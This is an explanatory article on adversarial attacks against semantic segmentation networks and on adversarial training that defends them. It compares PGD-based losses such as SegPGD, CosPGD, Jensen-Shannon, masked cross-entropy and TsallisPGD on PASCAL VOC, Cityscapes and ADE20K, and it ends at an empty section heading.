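# Adversarial training of semantic segmentation networks

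## What is adversarial training of a segmentation network, and how is success measured?

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. Driving systems use it to locate cars and pedestrians, and medical software uses it to outline organs. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but a small change computed to mislead a network can make it mislabel almost every pixel. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and the original is called a clean image. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by training the network on adversarial examples, which the training program recomputes against the current network at every update.

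Adversarial training comes from image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole image. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Athalye and colleagues broke a set of published defences for classifiers in 2018, and that adversarial training was among the few that withstood their attacks. A segmentation network labels each pixel, which complicates both the attack and the scoring.

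### Pixel-wise prediction and its loss

For every pixel of an image, a segmentation network returns K numbers, one for each class it knows. These numbers are logits, raw scores with no fixed scale, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction for that pixel. The softmax function turns the logits $u_1,\dots,u_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}.$$

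If $y$ is the right class, the cross-entropy loss of the pixel is $-\log p_y$. It is zero when the network gives the right class a probability of one, about 0.7 when the probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and it has no upper limit. The loss of an image with $N$ pixels is the average

$$L(\theta, x, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{i,y_i},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the map of correct labels. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this number. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to raise it, although cross-entropy turns out to be a poor guide for that purpose, because pixels that are already wrong come to dominate the average. There are a great many pixels to turn: Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*,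 put the number at 100,000 or more per image.

### How large a change?

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The usual limit is a radius, written ε, which caps the change to any single colour value. It is also called an ℓ∞ bound, because the ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is its largest absolute entry. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the scale. A grey pixel with the values (128, 128, 128) may become (136, 120, 131) but not (137, 128, 128). The radius does not limit how many pixels change, and an attack normally alters nearly all of them.

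Whether a person notices the perturbation depends on how closely they look. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested radii from 0.25 to 32 levels. They described a perturbation of 8 levels as "visible when looking carefully on screen", and stopped at 32 because the change was conspicuous by then. A radius of 0.25 is so small that rounding to whole levels usually restores the original colours, but every network they tested still lost at least 9% of its score at that radius. Most work on robust segmentation has settled on 8/255, which is small but not quite imperceptible.

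### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for a damaging perturbation within the radius is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the clean image $x$ plus random noise, drawn evenly between −ε and +ε for each colour value, and then repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the sign, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, however strongly it affects the loss. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips each value to within ε of the clean image and to the range of valid colours. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at its clean level reaches the ε limit after four steps in the same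 direction. Later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign.

An attack step is one gradient computation followed by one such update, and PGD100 is PGD with 100 steps. The oldest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. Shafahi and colleagues explain that researchers first added the random start to FGSM to attack classifiers that relied on gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient gives little help in finding them. All of these attacks assume that the attacker has the network's weights, which are needed to compute the gradient.

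### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work uses. They looked for weights that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

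In practice, the program alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the inner maximum, and the trainer's problem, which is the outer minimum. For each batch of training images, it freezes the weights and runs k steps of PGD on each image. Then it makes one ordinary weight update using the perturbed images and their correct labels. It discards the perturbations afterward because the weights have changed and the next batch needs new ones. Researchers call the procedure PGD3-AT when it uses three PGD steps.

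If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, the network would be safe on those images against every perturbation inside the radius. PGD only approximates this maximum. For classifiers, Mądry and colleagues had grounds for trusting the approximation, because when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They ran that test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are very small and have one label each. The result is little evidence about segmentation of an image with 100,000 labels, where the average loss can be high while many pixels are still classified correctly.

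Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, which is about as much work as a weight update, so k steps plus the update take roughly k + 1 times the work of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) puts the factor at k, which leaves out the final pass for the weights. Measured times are close to these estimates. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training of a classifier and 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training, a factor of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, two steps took 2.5 times as long as none. By the k + 1 estimate, PGD3-AT takes about four times as much work as ordinary training, and strengthening the attack with more steps adds to this.

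### Pixel accuracy, IoU and mIoU

Two scores dominate the literature. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the right class. Intersection over union, or IoU, belongs to one class at a time. Let TP be the number of pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, FP the number it gives to the class wrongly, and FN the number of the class's own pixels that it misses. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

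The mean IoU over all classes is called mIoU, or mean IU in some papers, such as *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016).

Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely, as a ten-pixel image shows. Eight pixels are road and two are pedestrian, and the network labels all ten correctly on the clean image, so both scores are 100%. An attack then makes the network label the two pedestrian pixels as road, and accuracy falls to 80%. For road, TP is 8, FP is 2 and FN is 0, so the IoU is 8/10. For pedestrian, TP is 0, so the IoU is 0 and the mIoU is 40%. If the attack had instead made the network label two road pixels as pedestrian, enlarging the pedestrian rather than erasing it, accuracy would still be 80%, but the IoU would be 6/8 for road and 2/4 for pedestrian, and the mIoU would be 62.5%.

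Attacks like the one in this example have been demonstrated. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Metzen and colleagues computed perturbations that remove pedestrians from a network's segmentation of road scenes. Pixel accuracy and mIoU can also diverge without an attack. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) point out in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* that pixel accuracy mostly reflects a few large classes such as wall and floor. In their comparison, two early networks, FCN-8s and SegNet, labeled 71.3% and 71.0% of pixels correctly, but their mIoU was 29.4% and 21.6%.

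The usual mIoU pools the pixels of all test images before computing each class's IoU. Computing IoU for each image and then averaging gives a different number. Papers also differ on whether to count background pixels. Many leave them out, but Croce and colleagues object that no real attacker would confine the damage to the foreground, and they train and test with background as an ordinary class.

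Applied to clean images, these scores are clean accuracy and clean mIoU. Applied to adversarial examples, they are robust accuracy and robust mIoU, and here the numbers need care. The true robust accuracy of a network at radius ε is its accuracy under the worst perturbation that the radius allows:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} A(x+\delta) \;\le\; A(x+\delta_{\text{found}}).$$

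An attack finds a perturbation $\delta_{\text{found}}$, which may not be the most damaging one possible. A published figure of 50% therefore means that the network gets at most 50% of pixels right against the worst perturbation, and a better attack could later lower the figure to 10% without any change to the network. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, treat every robust score as an upper bound for this reason. They run ten attacks on each image and keep the most damaging result.

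### The datasets and the networks

Three collections of labelled images supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Classes scored | Training / validation / test images | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 21, with background | 1,464 / 1,449 / 1,456 | photographs from the internet |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 2,975 / 500 / 1,525 | street scenes from a moving car |
| ADE20K | 150 | 20,210 / 2,000 / 3,000 | everyday scenes of many kinds |

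The PASCAL VOC counts come from the catalogue Dataset Ninja. Researchers often use extra annotations to enlarge PASCAL VOC's small training set to about 10,000 images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports that labelling and checking each of the 5,000 finely annotated images took more than an hour and a half on average. It defines 30 classes and excludes the rarest ones from the benchmark.

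ADE20K is the hardest of the three. It has seven times as many classes as PASCAL VOC, its scenes are crowded, and many of its objects are small. Zhou and colleagues found that networks do best on sky, building and road and worst on objects such as trays and glasses. The labels are also less certain. When the dataset's single annotator relabelled 61 images after six months, 82.4% of pixels got the same label as before, whereas two different annotators of Cityscapes agreed on 96%. These differences have a large effect on scores. Croce and colleagues adversarially trained the same design on each dataset separately, and it reached a clean mIoU of 75.9% on PASCAL VOC and 31.7% on ADE20K. For that reason alone, robust scores from different datasets cannot be compared.

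Four network designs recur in the experiments. Each has a backbone that extracts features and a second part that turns those features into a label map. The backbone is usually trained first to classify ImageNet images.

- PSPNet, from *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (2016), pools the backbone's features over the whole image, over half of it and over smaller portions, so that the surroundings inform the label of each pixel.
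- DeepLabv3, by Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, widens the view with atrous convolutions, filters whose sampling points lie several pixels apart, at several spacings at once.
- UPerNet, from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), applies PSPNet's pooling to the last layer of the backbone and merges the result with features from earlier, finer layers.
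- Segmenter, by Strudel, Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Segmenter*, cuts the image into patches, processes them with a Vision Transformer, which can relate any patch to any other from the first layer on, and reads the classes off the patch features.

These designs are no longer the newest. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) showed that a large, plain Vision Transformer with enough prior training does about as well without such added parts. But robustness research still uses the older designs. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests on PSPNet, UPerNet and Segmenter and on the same three datasets.

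### The first attacks and the belief they left

The first large-scale attacks on segmentation networks appeared in 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) chose a wrong class for each pixel and altered the image in up to 200 gradient steps towards those classes. On PASCAL VOC images, the mIoU of one network fell from 65.5% to 4.1%, and in their printed example no colour value changed by as much as ten levels. Perturbations with shuffled rows and columns left the mIoU at 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern, not the amount of noise. The patterns were also specific to the network, since they lowered the mIoU of a DeepLab network with a different backbone only from 76.1% to 74.0%.

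Arnab and colleagues then compared eight architectures and found that their robustness differed markedly. The most robust was a version of DeepLab v2, a forerunner of DeepLabv3, that processes the image at three sizes and combines the results. At a radius of 8 levels, it kept 21.5% of its clean IoU under their strongest attack, compared with 15.5% for the same network using only the full-size image. An attack computed on a half-size copy of the image did not measurably harm the full-size network. They recommended that designers of safety-critical systems consider such "inherent robustness" when choosing a network.

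These results led to a belief that segmentation networks are somewhat robust to attack by nature. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attribute one form of this belief to the poor transfer of perturbations between networks and between image sizes, and note that later work refuted it with perturbations that transferred better. Matyasko and colleagues describe a broader form, that segmentation networks are more robust than classifiers. They call it mistaken and attribute it to early attacks that only maximised the average loss over all pixels.

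The 2017 experiments gave the broad form little support. Arnab and colleagues found that none of their networks did well under the iterative attack, and that defences such as blurring or recompressing the image lost most of their benefit once the attack took them into account. Their rule for the number of steps also allowed only ten at a radius of 8 levels, compared with the 200 that Xie and colleagues permitted. A score of 21.5% after ten steps could therefore mean either that the network is robust or that the attack stopped too soon.

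## Why is it hard to fool every pixel at once, and how do segmentation attacks do it?

An attack can fail because it takes too few steps, or because it maximises a loss that keeps rising while no further pixels become wrong. The second failure hardly matters in image classification, because a higher loss on the single label means that the right class has lost probability, and the attacker can stop once the label changes. A segmentation attack has to continue after the first label changes, because one perturbation must flip every label in the image. The ADE20K crops that Croce and colleagues use measure 512 by 512 pixels, so the attacker has 262,144 labels to flip and 786,432 colour values to change. A segmentation network uses the surroundings of each pixel to classify it, so one colour value affects the logits of many pixels. PGD can only move that value up or down at each step, and a move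 that helps to flip one pixel may make its neighbour harder to flip.

### How cross-entropy divides the gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the summed loss, and the chain rule splits that gradient into one contribution per pixel:

$$\nabla_x \sum_i L_i = \sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla_x u_{ik},$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $i$. The factor $\nabla_x u_{ik}$ describes how the image affects the logit. It differs from pixel to pixel, and no choice of loss changes it. The loss enters only through $\partial L_i/\partial u_{ik}$, which acts as the weight of pixel $i$ in the sum. For cross-entropy, it equals $p_k$ for each wrong class and $p_y - 1$ for the right one. Croce and colleagues bound its squared length for a single pixel:

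$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

The right class contributes $(1-p_y)^2$ to the squared length, and each wrong class contributes the square of its own probability. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1-p_y$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because a number between zero and one is at least as large as its square. Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls, so a pixel gains weight as it becomes more wrong. A tighter upper bound is $2(1-p_y)^2$, because positive numbers that add up to $1-p_y$ have squares that add up to at most $(1-p_y)^2$. The length is therefore between $1-p_y$ and about 1.4 times that.

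If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 at one pixel and 0.9 at another, the first pixel is already misclassified and the second is still classified correctly. Their weights are about 0.99 and 0.1, so the misclassified pixel counts about ten times as much. With 21 classes, the exact ratio is between 7 and 14, depending on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes.

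A colour value can affect both pixels equally strongly but in opposite directions, so that raising it makes the wrong pixel more wrong and the correct pixel safer. The two contributions then add up to 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. Because the sum is positive, PGD raises the value by a full step α. This gains the attacker nothing on the wrong pixel, which was already fooled, and makes the correct one harder to fool. PGD keeps only the sign of the sum, so only the pixels' relative weights matter, and multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant would change nothing.

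The value of the loss is just as misleading. At a pixel that is already misclassified, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the total loss. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.45 at a correctly classified pixel adds only 0.7, even though that may be enough to flip the prediction. Gu and colleagues tracked the loss from misclassified and correctly classified pixels separately while attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, and found that most of the total came from the misclassified ones. They therefore judge an attack's progress by the share of misclassified pixels instead of by the loss.

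### Dropping the pixels that are already wrong

The obvious remedy is to leave the wrong pixels out of the sum, and Xie and colleagues did so in their 2017 attack, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG. It picks the target classes with a random permutation π for each image, so that "train" might be the target for every dog pixel. At each step it collects the set $C$ of pixels that the network still labels correctly and lowers

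$$\sum_{i\in C}\big(u_{i,y_i} - u_{i,\pi(y_i)}\big),$$

which is the total lead of the right classes over the target classes. The formula uses the logits directly, without the softmax, so every pixel in $C$ has the same weight however confident the network is. Cross-entropy lacks this property. A correct pixel with a probability of 0.999 has about a hundredth of the weight of one with 0.9, and the reweighted versions of cross-entropy that followed DAG do little to change that.

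Unlike PGD, DAG also rescales the summed gradient so that its largest entry is half a colour level, and it imposes no radius. It needed an average of 54 steps against a network built on the early image classifier VGG and 32 against one built on the older AlexNet. After 200 steps, it had failed to converge on fewer than 1% of the images. The root-mean-square change per pixel stayed below one colour level. These figures slightly overstate the attack's strength, because Xie and colleagues did not try to flip background pixels.

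Fooling every pixel is harder on street scenes. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation (2022)* reports that DAG rarely fools all pixels on datasets like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of steps, and that the released DAG code therefore stops once 99% of pixels are wrong.

### SegPGD and its schedule

Gu and colleagues argue that ignoring the wrong pixels altogether is a mistake. The next steps take no account of these pixels, so some of them drift back to the right class. SegPGD therefore keeps both groups and changes their weights during the attack. With $C$ for the correct pixels and $W$ for the wrong ones, it maximises

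$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in C} L_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in W} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At λ = 0 only the correct pixels count, and at λ = 1/2 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to a constant factor. The schedule moves from the first case almost to the second. The table follows it through an attack of 20 steps. The last two columns multiply each group's weight by the cross-entropy weight of the example pixels.

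| Step | λ | Weight of group C | Weight of group W | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.053 | 0.470 |

The correct pixel outweighs the wrong one for only the first four steps. A less extreme wrong pixel with a probability of 0.3 matches the correct one at step 6. SegPGD thus corrects the imbalance thoroughly at the start but only slightly at the end, when it is close to plain PGD.

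Gu and colleagues also tried other schedules for λ. Logarithmic and exponential curves between the same endpoints worked about as well as the straight line, but fixed values such as 0, 0.1 or 0.3 did worse. They describe DAG as essentially the λ = 0 case. With equal computing time, SegPGD lowered the mIoU of networks trained with PGD3-AT further than DAG did.

To explain why SegPGD beats PGD at an equal number of steps, the SegPGD paper gives what it calls a convergence analysis. The analysis covers the first step, where λ is zero and the update depends only on the loss at correctly classified pixels. Pixels that the network gets wrong without any attack are mostly insensitive to small changes, so they stay wrong anyway. PGD's first update also includes the loss at those pixels, so it should flip fewer new ones. For later steps, the paper notes that SegPGD gives more weight to correct pixels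 and relies on measured curves. The first-step argument is plausible and experiments support it, but the paper derives no convergence rate and doesn't prove that SegPGD ends up ahead.

The experiments support this argument. With a single step, ordinary FGSM lowers the mIoU of a normally trained PSPNet on PASCAL VOC from 76.6% to 36.8%, and the version that counts only correct pixels lowers it to 30.8%. On the PGD3-AT version of the network, the gap is smaller, with mIoUs of 55.3% and 54.0% respectively. With 100 steps on that same network, the gap is wider, as PGD leaves an mIoU of 13.9% and SegPGD leaves 9.7%.

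### Weights that follow the network's confidence

SegPGD gives all misclassified pixels the same weight, whether the correct class is a close second or has a probability near zero. A pixel's weight also jumps when its prediction changes between correct and wrong. Two later losses replace this jump with a smooth curve.

CosPGD, from 2023, multiplies the cross-entropy of each pixel by a cosine similarity. In the notation of Croce and colleagues, its loss for one pixel is

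$$\frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2}\cdot(-\log p_y),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes each logit separately into the range from 0 to 1. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the squeezed logits and the vector that has a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. It is close to one when the right class dominates and close to zero when the network confidently prefers another class. CosPGD needs no schedule, because each pixel's weight changes with the prediction.

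With two classes whose logits are centred on zero, the cosine is 0.95 for the example's correctly classified pixel and 0.10 for the misclassified one. If the attack treats the cosine as a constant when it computes the gradient, the two pixels get almost equal weights, 0.095 and 0.099. These weights depend on the centring, because adding the same number to all of a pixel's logits changes the sigmoids, and therefore the weight, but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

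Croce and colleagues proposed a loss without this dependence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by comparing each with their average. When one of them puts all its probability on class $y$, it becomes

$$D_{JS} = \frac12\log\frac{2}{1+p_y} + \frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log\frac{2p_k}{\delta_{yk}+p_k},$$

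where $\delta_{yk}$ is one for the right class and zero for the others. The value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so no single pixel can dominate the total as it can under cross-entropy. Their derivation of the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{JS}}{\partial u_k} = \frac12\,p_y\log\!\Big(\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}\Big)\,(p_k-\delta_{yk}).$$

The last bracket is the gradient of cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon loss therefore amounts to cross-entropy with an extra weight of $\tfrac12 p_y\log((1+p_y)/p_y)$, which vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero. In the two-pixel example, the wrong pixel now counts 0.023 and the correct one 0.034. Pixels with $p_y$ near 0.32 count most, and many of their labels are about to flip.

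Croce and colleagues point out that such a loss would be a poor choice for a classifier, because an attack that starts from a confidently wrong prediction would have almost no gradient to follow. In segmentation the vanishing gradient is useful, because the attack can still follow gradients from thousands of other pixels. It also reduces the drift seen in DAG, because when a wrong pixel begins to recover, $p_y$ rises and the pixel regains weight before its label flips back.

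### Masking again, with a different result

In the same paper, Croce and colleagues returned to the idea of counting only correct pixels. Their masked cross-entropy is the ordinary loss multiplied by one for a correct pixel and by zero for a wrong one:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k u_k = y\big]\cdot(-\log p_y).$$

Masked cross-entropy is SegPGD with λ held at zero, the setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that pixels may oscillate between wrong and correct. Even so, masked cross-entropy was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of network and radius, each with 300 steps.

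The radius is part of the explanation. Croce and colleagues conjecture that at a large radius the attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely become correct again, so it can safely ignore them. At a small radius, many misclassified pixels sit just past the boundary and become correct again when the attack ignores them. Their results fit this account. They attacked a UPerNet adversarially trained on PASCAL VOC from a robust initialisation, meaning that its backbone had already been adversarially trained as a classifier. At a radius of 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss was slightly stronger, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct compared with 89.2% for masked cross-entropy. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy was stronger, leaving 31.5% correct compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon.

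The radius cannot be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues worked at 8/255 with much weaker networks, on which nearly all pixels end up wrong, and there the conjecture predicts that masking should do well. Their attack moved every colour value by a fixed 0.01 per step, about a third of the radius, and steps of that size can easily make a masked pixel correct again. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its step size as the loss progresses. Their attack ran for 300 steps, with twice the intended radius for the first 90, one and a half times for the next 90, and the radius itself for the last 120. Many pixels may therefore be misclassified by a wide margin before the radius shrinks. No experiment in either paper separates these effects.

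A class-balanced version of the masked loss divides each pixel's term by $N_y$, the number of pixels of its class in the training images. A pixel of a rare class such as bicycle then counts for much more than a pixel of road. This weighting is meant to lower mIoU, which counts every class equally, and is derived from an upper bound on mIoU in terms of class accuracies. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 cases. On the UPerNet at 12/255, it cut mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced version, but left 36.9% of pixels correct, compared with 31.5%, so the better loss depends on which score the attacker wants to lower.

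Masked cross-entropy also compared well with ALMA prox, an attack with a different goal. ALMA prox, from *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation*, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. Croce and colleagues counted the images on which each attack failed to reach 99% within a given radius. The two attacks did about equally well on a normally trained UPerNet. On the adversarially trained version, within a radius of 32/255, ALMA prox failed on 77% of 160 images after 500 steps, while masked cross-entropy failed on none after 300.

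### Tsallis cross-entropy

The losses so far each fix one way of dividing weight between confident and doubtful pixels. Matyasko and colleagues introduced a family of losses in which a single number, $q$, sets the division. It rests on the Tsallis cross-entropy,

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad q \ne 1,$$

which turns into ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1. For $q$ below 1 the loss cannot exceed $1/(1-q)$. Its derivative with respect to $p_y$ is $-p_y^{-q}$, and that of cross-entropy is $-1/p_y$. Dividing one by the other gives

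$$\nabla L_q = p_y^{\,1-q}\,\nabla L_{CE}.$$

Each pixel's cross-entropy gradient thus keeps its direction but is scaled by $p_y^{1-q}$. At $q = 0$ the loss is $1-p_y$. Its average over the image is the expected share of wrong pixels if each label were drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities, so it is a smooth substitute for the pixel error.

The new weight shrinks as a pixel becomes more wrong, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as a pixel becomes more surely correct. The product therefore peaks somewhere in between. Matyasko and colleagues locate the peak by maximising the lower bound on the gradient, which is proportional to $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $(1-q)/p = 1/(1-p)$, and hence

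$$p^{\star} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

This result applies to the bound, and it is also exact for the gradient if the wrong classes keep the same shares of the remaining probability. The peak is at 0.75 for $q=-2$, 0.5 for $q=0$, 1/3 for $q=0.5$ and 0 for $q=1$.

Setting $q = 0$ reverses which of the two example pixels has the larger weight. The correct pixel has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the wrong one 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the correct pixel now counts about nine times as much.

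| Loss | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) | Heavier pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (q = 1) | 0.99 | 0.10 | wrong, 10 to 1 |
| CosPGD, two classes, centred logits | 0.099 | 0.095 | about equal |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.095 | about equal |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.023 | 0.034 | correct, 1.5 to 1 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.0099 | 0.090 | correct, 9 to 1 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.000001 | 0.073 | correct, about 74,000 to 1 |
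| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.10 | correct only |

At $q=-2$ the loss behaves almost like a mask on this pair, except that the weight returns gradually as a wrong pixel moves back toward the correct class. The Jensen-Shannon loss peaks at nearly the same probability as $q=0.5$ and performs similarly. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 8/255, Matyasko and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 74.0% with Jensen-Shannon and 73.9% with $q=0.5$.

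They tested six fixed values of $q$ between −3 and 1 on one adversarially trained network per dataset, and no value was best in every case. On PASCAL VOC, accuracy fell most with $q$ = 0.5 at a radius of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. The same values were the most damaging on ADE20K. On both datasets, then, the best attack became more like masking as the radius grew, as the conjecture about masked cross-entropy predicts. The pattern did not hold on Cityscapes, which they tested at much smaller radii on a weaker network.

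Running several values of $q$ and keeping the most damaging result for each image lowered accuracy further. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, accuracy fell to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for the best single value. Matyasko and colleagues infer that different values expose different groups of pixels. Because the results were selected image by image, the figures are more direct evidence that the most effective value differs between images.

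TsallisPGD aims to get this benefit from one run by changing $q$ during the attack. Of six linear schedules, the one from −2 to 1 had the best average rank on held-out validation images. The attack therefore begins with pixels that the network labels correctly and with some confidence, moves on to more doubtful ones, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD shifts its focus in the same direction, but much sooner. In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel stays ahead for about the first 18% of a SegPGD run and about 83% of a TsallisPGD run. EroSeg, the attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness (2026)*, uses the opposite order, starting from correct pixels with low confidence and spreading to more stable ones.

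### Six losses under the same conditions

Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five other losses on seven networks at three radii each, for a total of 21 settings. Every attack ran for 300 steps from one random start, using APGD's step-size rule and the shrinking radius. The table shows the pixel accuracy after an attack with each loss on two of the adversarially trained networks, a UPerNet on PASCAL VOC and a Segmenter on ADE20K, and each loss's average rank over all 21 settings. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

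| Loss | VOC, 4/255 | VOC, 12/255 | ADE20K, 4/255 | ADE20K, 12/255 | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 53.1% | 57.0% | 19.8% | 5.95 | 5.86 |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 35.9% | 55.5% | 10.4% | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 38.4% | 55.6% | 10.7% | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| CosPGD | 88.8% | 34.6% | 55.7% | 9.6% | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 9.8% | 2.43 | 2.76 |
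| TsallisPGD | 88.7% | 30.7% | 55.4% | 9.1% | 1.38 | 1.57 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 settings on accuracy and in 13 on mIoU, though the margins are mostly small. The largest gap by far is between plain cross-entropy and all the alternatives. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, each of the five alternatives lowers accuracy by at least 14 percentage points more than cross-entropy does, and the best of them is less than one point ahead of the second best. TsallisPGD also loses in some settings. For example, on a Cityscapes PSPNet that had undergone an early form of adversarial training, it left 4.1% of pixels correct at 1/255, while masked cross-entropy left 2.7%.

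Using the same optimiser for every loss reverses an earlier ranking of CosPGD and Jensen-Shannon. In 2023, Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking radius, but ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD and a fixed step size. On the same type of UPerNet at 12/255, CosPGD then left 56.6% of pixels correct, compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon. With the same optimiser as the other losses, CosPGD leaves 34.6% correct and is stronger than Jensen-Shannon. Much of the new losses' apparent advantage in the 2023 comparison therefore came from the optimiser.

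The comparison leaves out the class-balanced masked loss, the only one of these losses designed to lower mIoU. Its results in the 2023 paper can be compared with those of TsallisPGD for the three networks with a robust initialisation, though the runs are separate and the clean mIoU differs by up to 0.7 points. The balanced loss lowers mIoU further than TsallisPGD in seven of the nine settings. On PASCAL VOC at 12/255, mIoU falls to 6.7% with the balanced loss and 9.7% with TsallisPGD. TsallisPGD's rank of 1.57 on mIoU therefore compares it only with attacks designed to lower accuracy.

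On the robust ADE20K networks, the choice among the better losses hardly matters at the smallest radius, 4/255. On the UPerNet, SegPGD, CosPGD and Jensen-Shannon all leave 55.9% of pixels correct, and TsallisPGD leaves 55.8%. On the Segmenter, the same four leave between 55.4% and 55.7%. Masked cross-entropy leaves over a percentage point more pixels correct on both networks, which fits the explanation that misclassified pixels become correct again at small radii. The four attacks agree so closely that they may be near the true robust accuracy, but this is limited evidence because they all follow reweighted versions of the same gradient and could miss the same perturbations.

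## How does divide-and-conquer adversarial training work?

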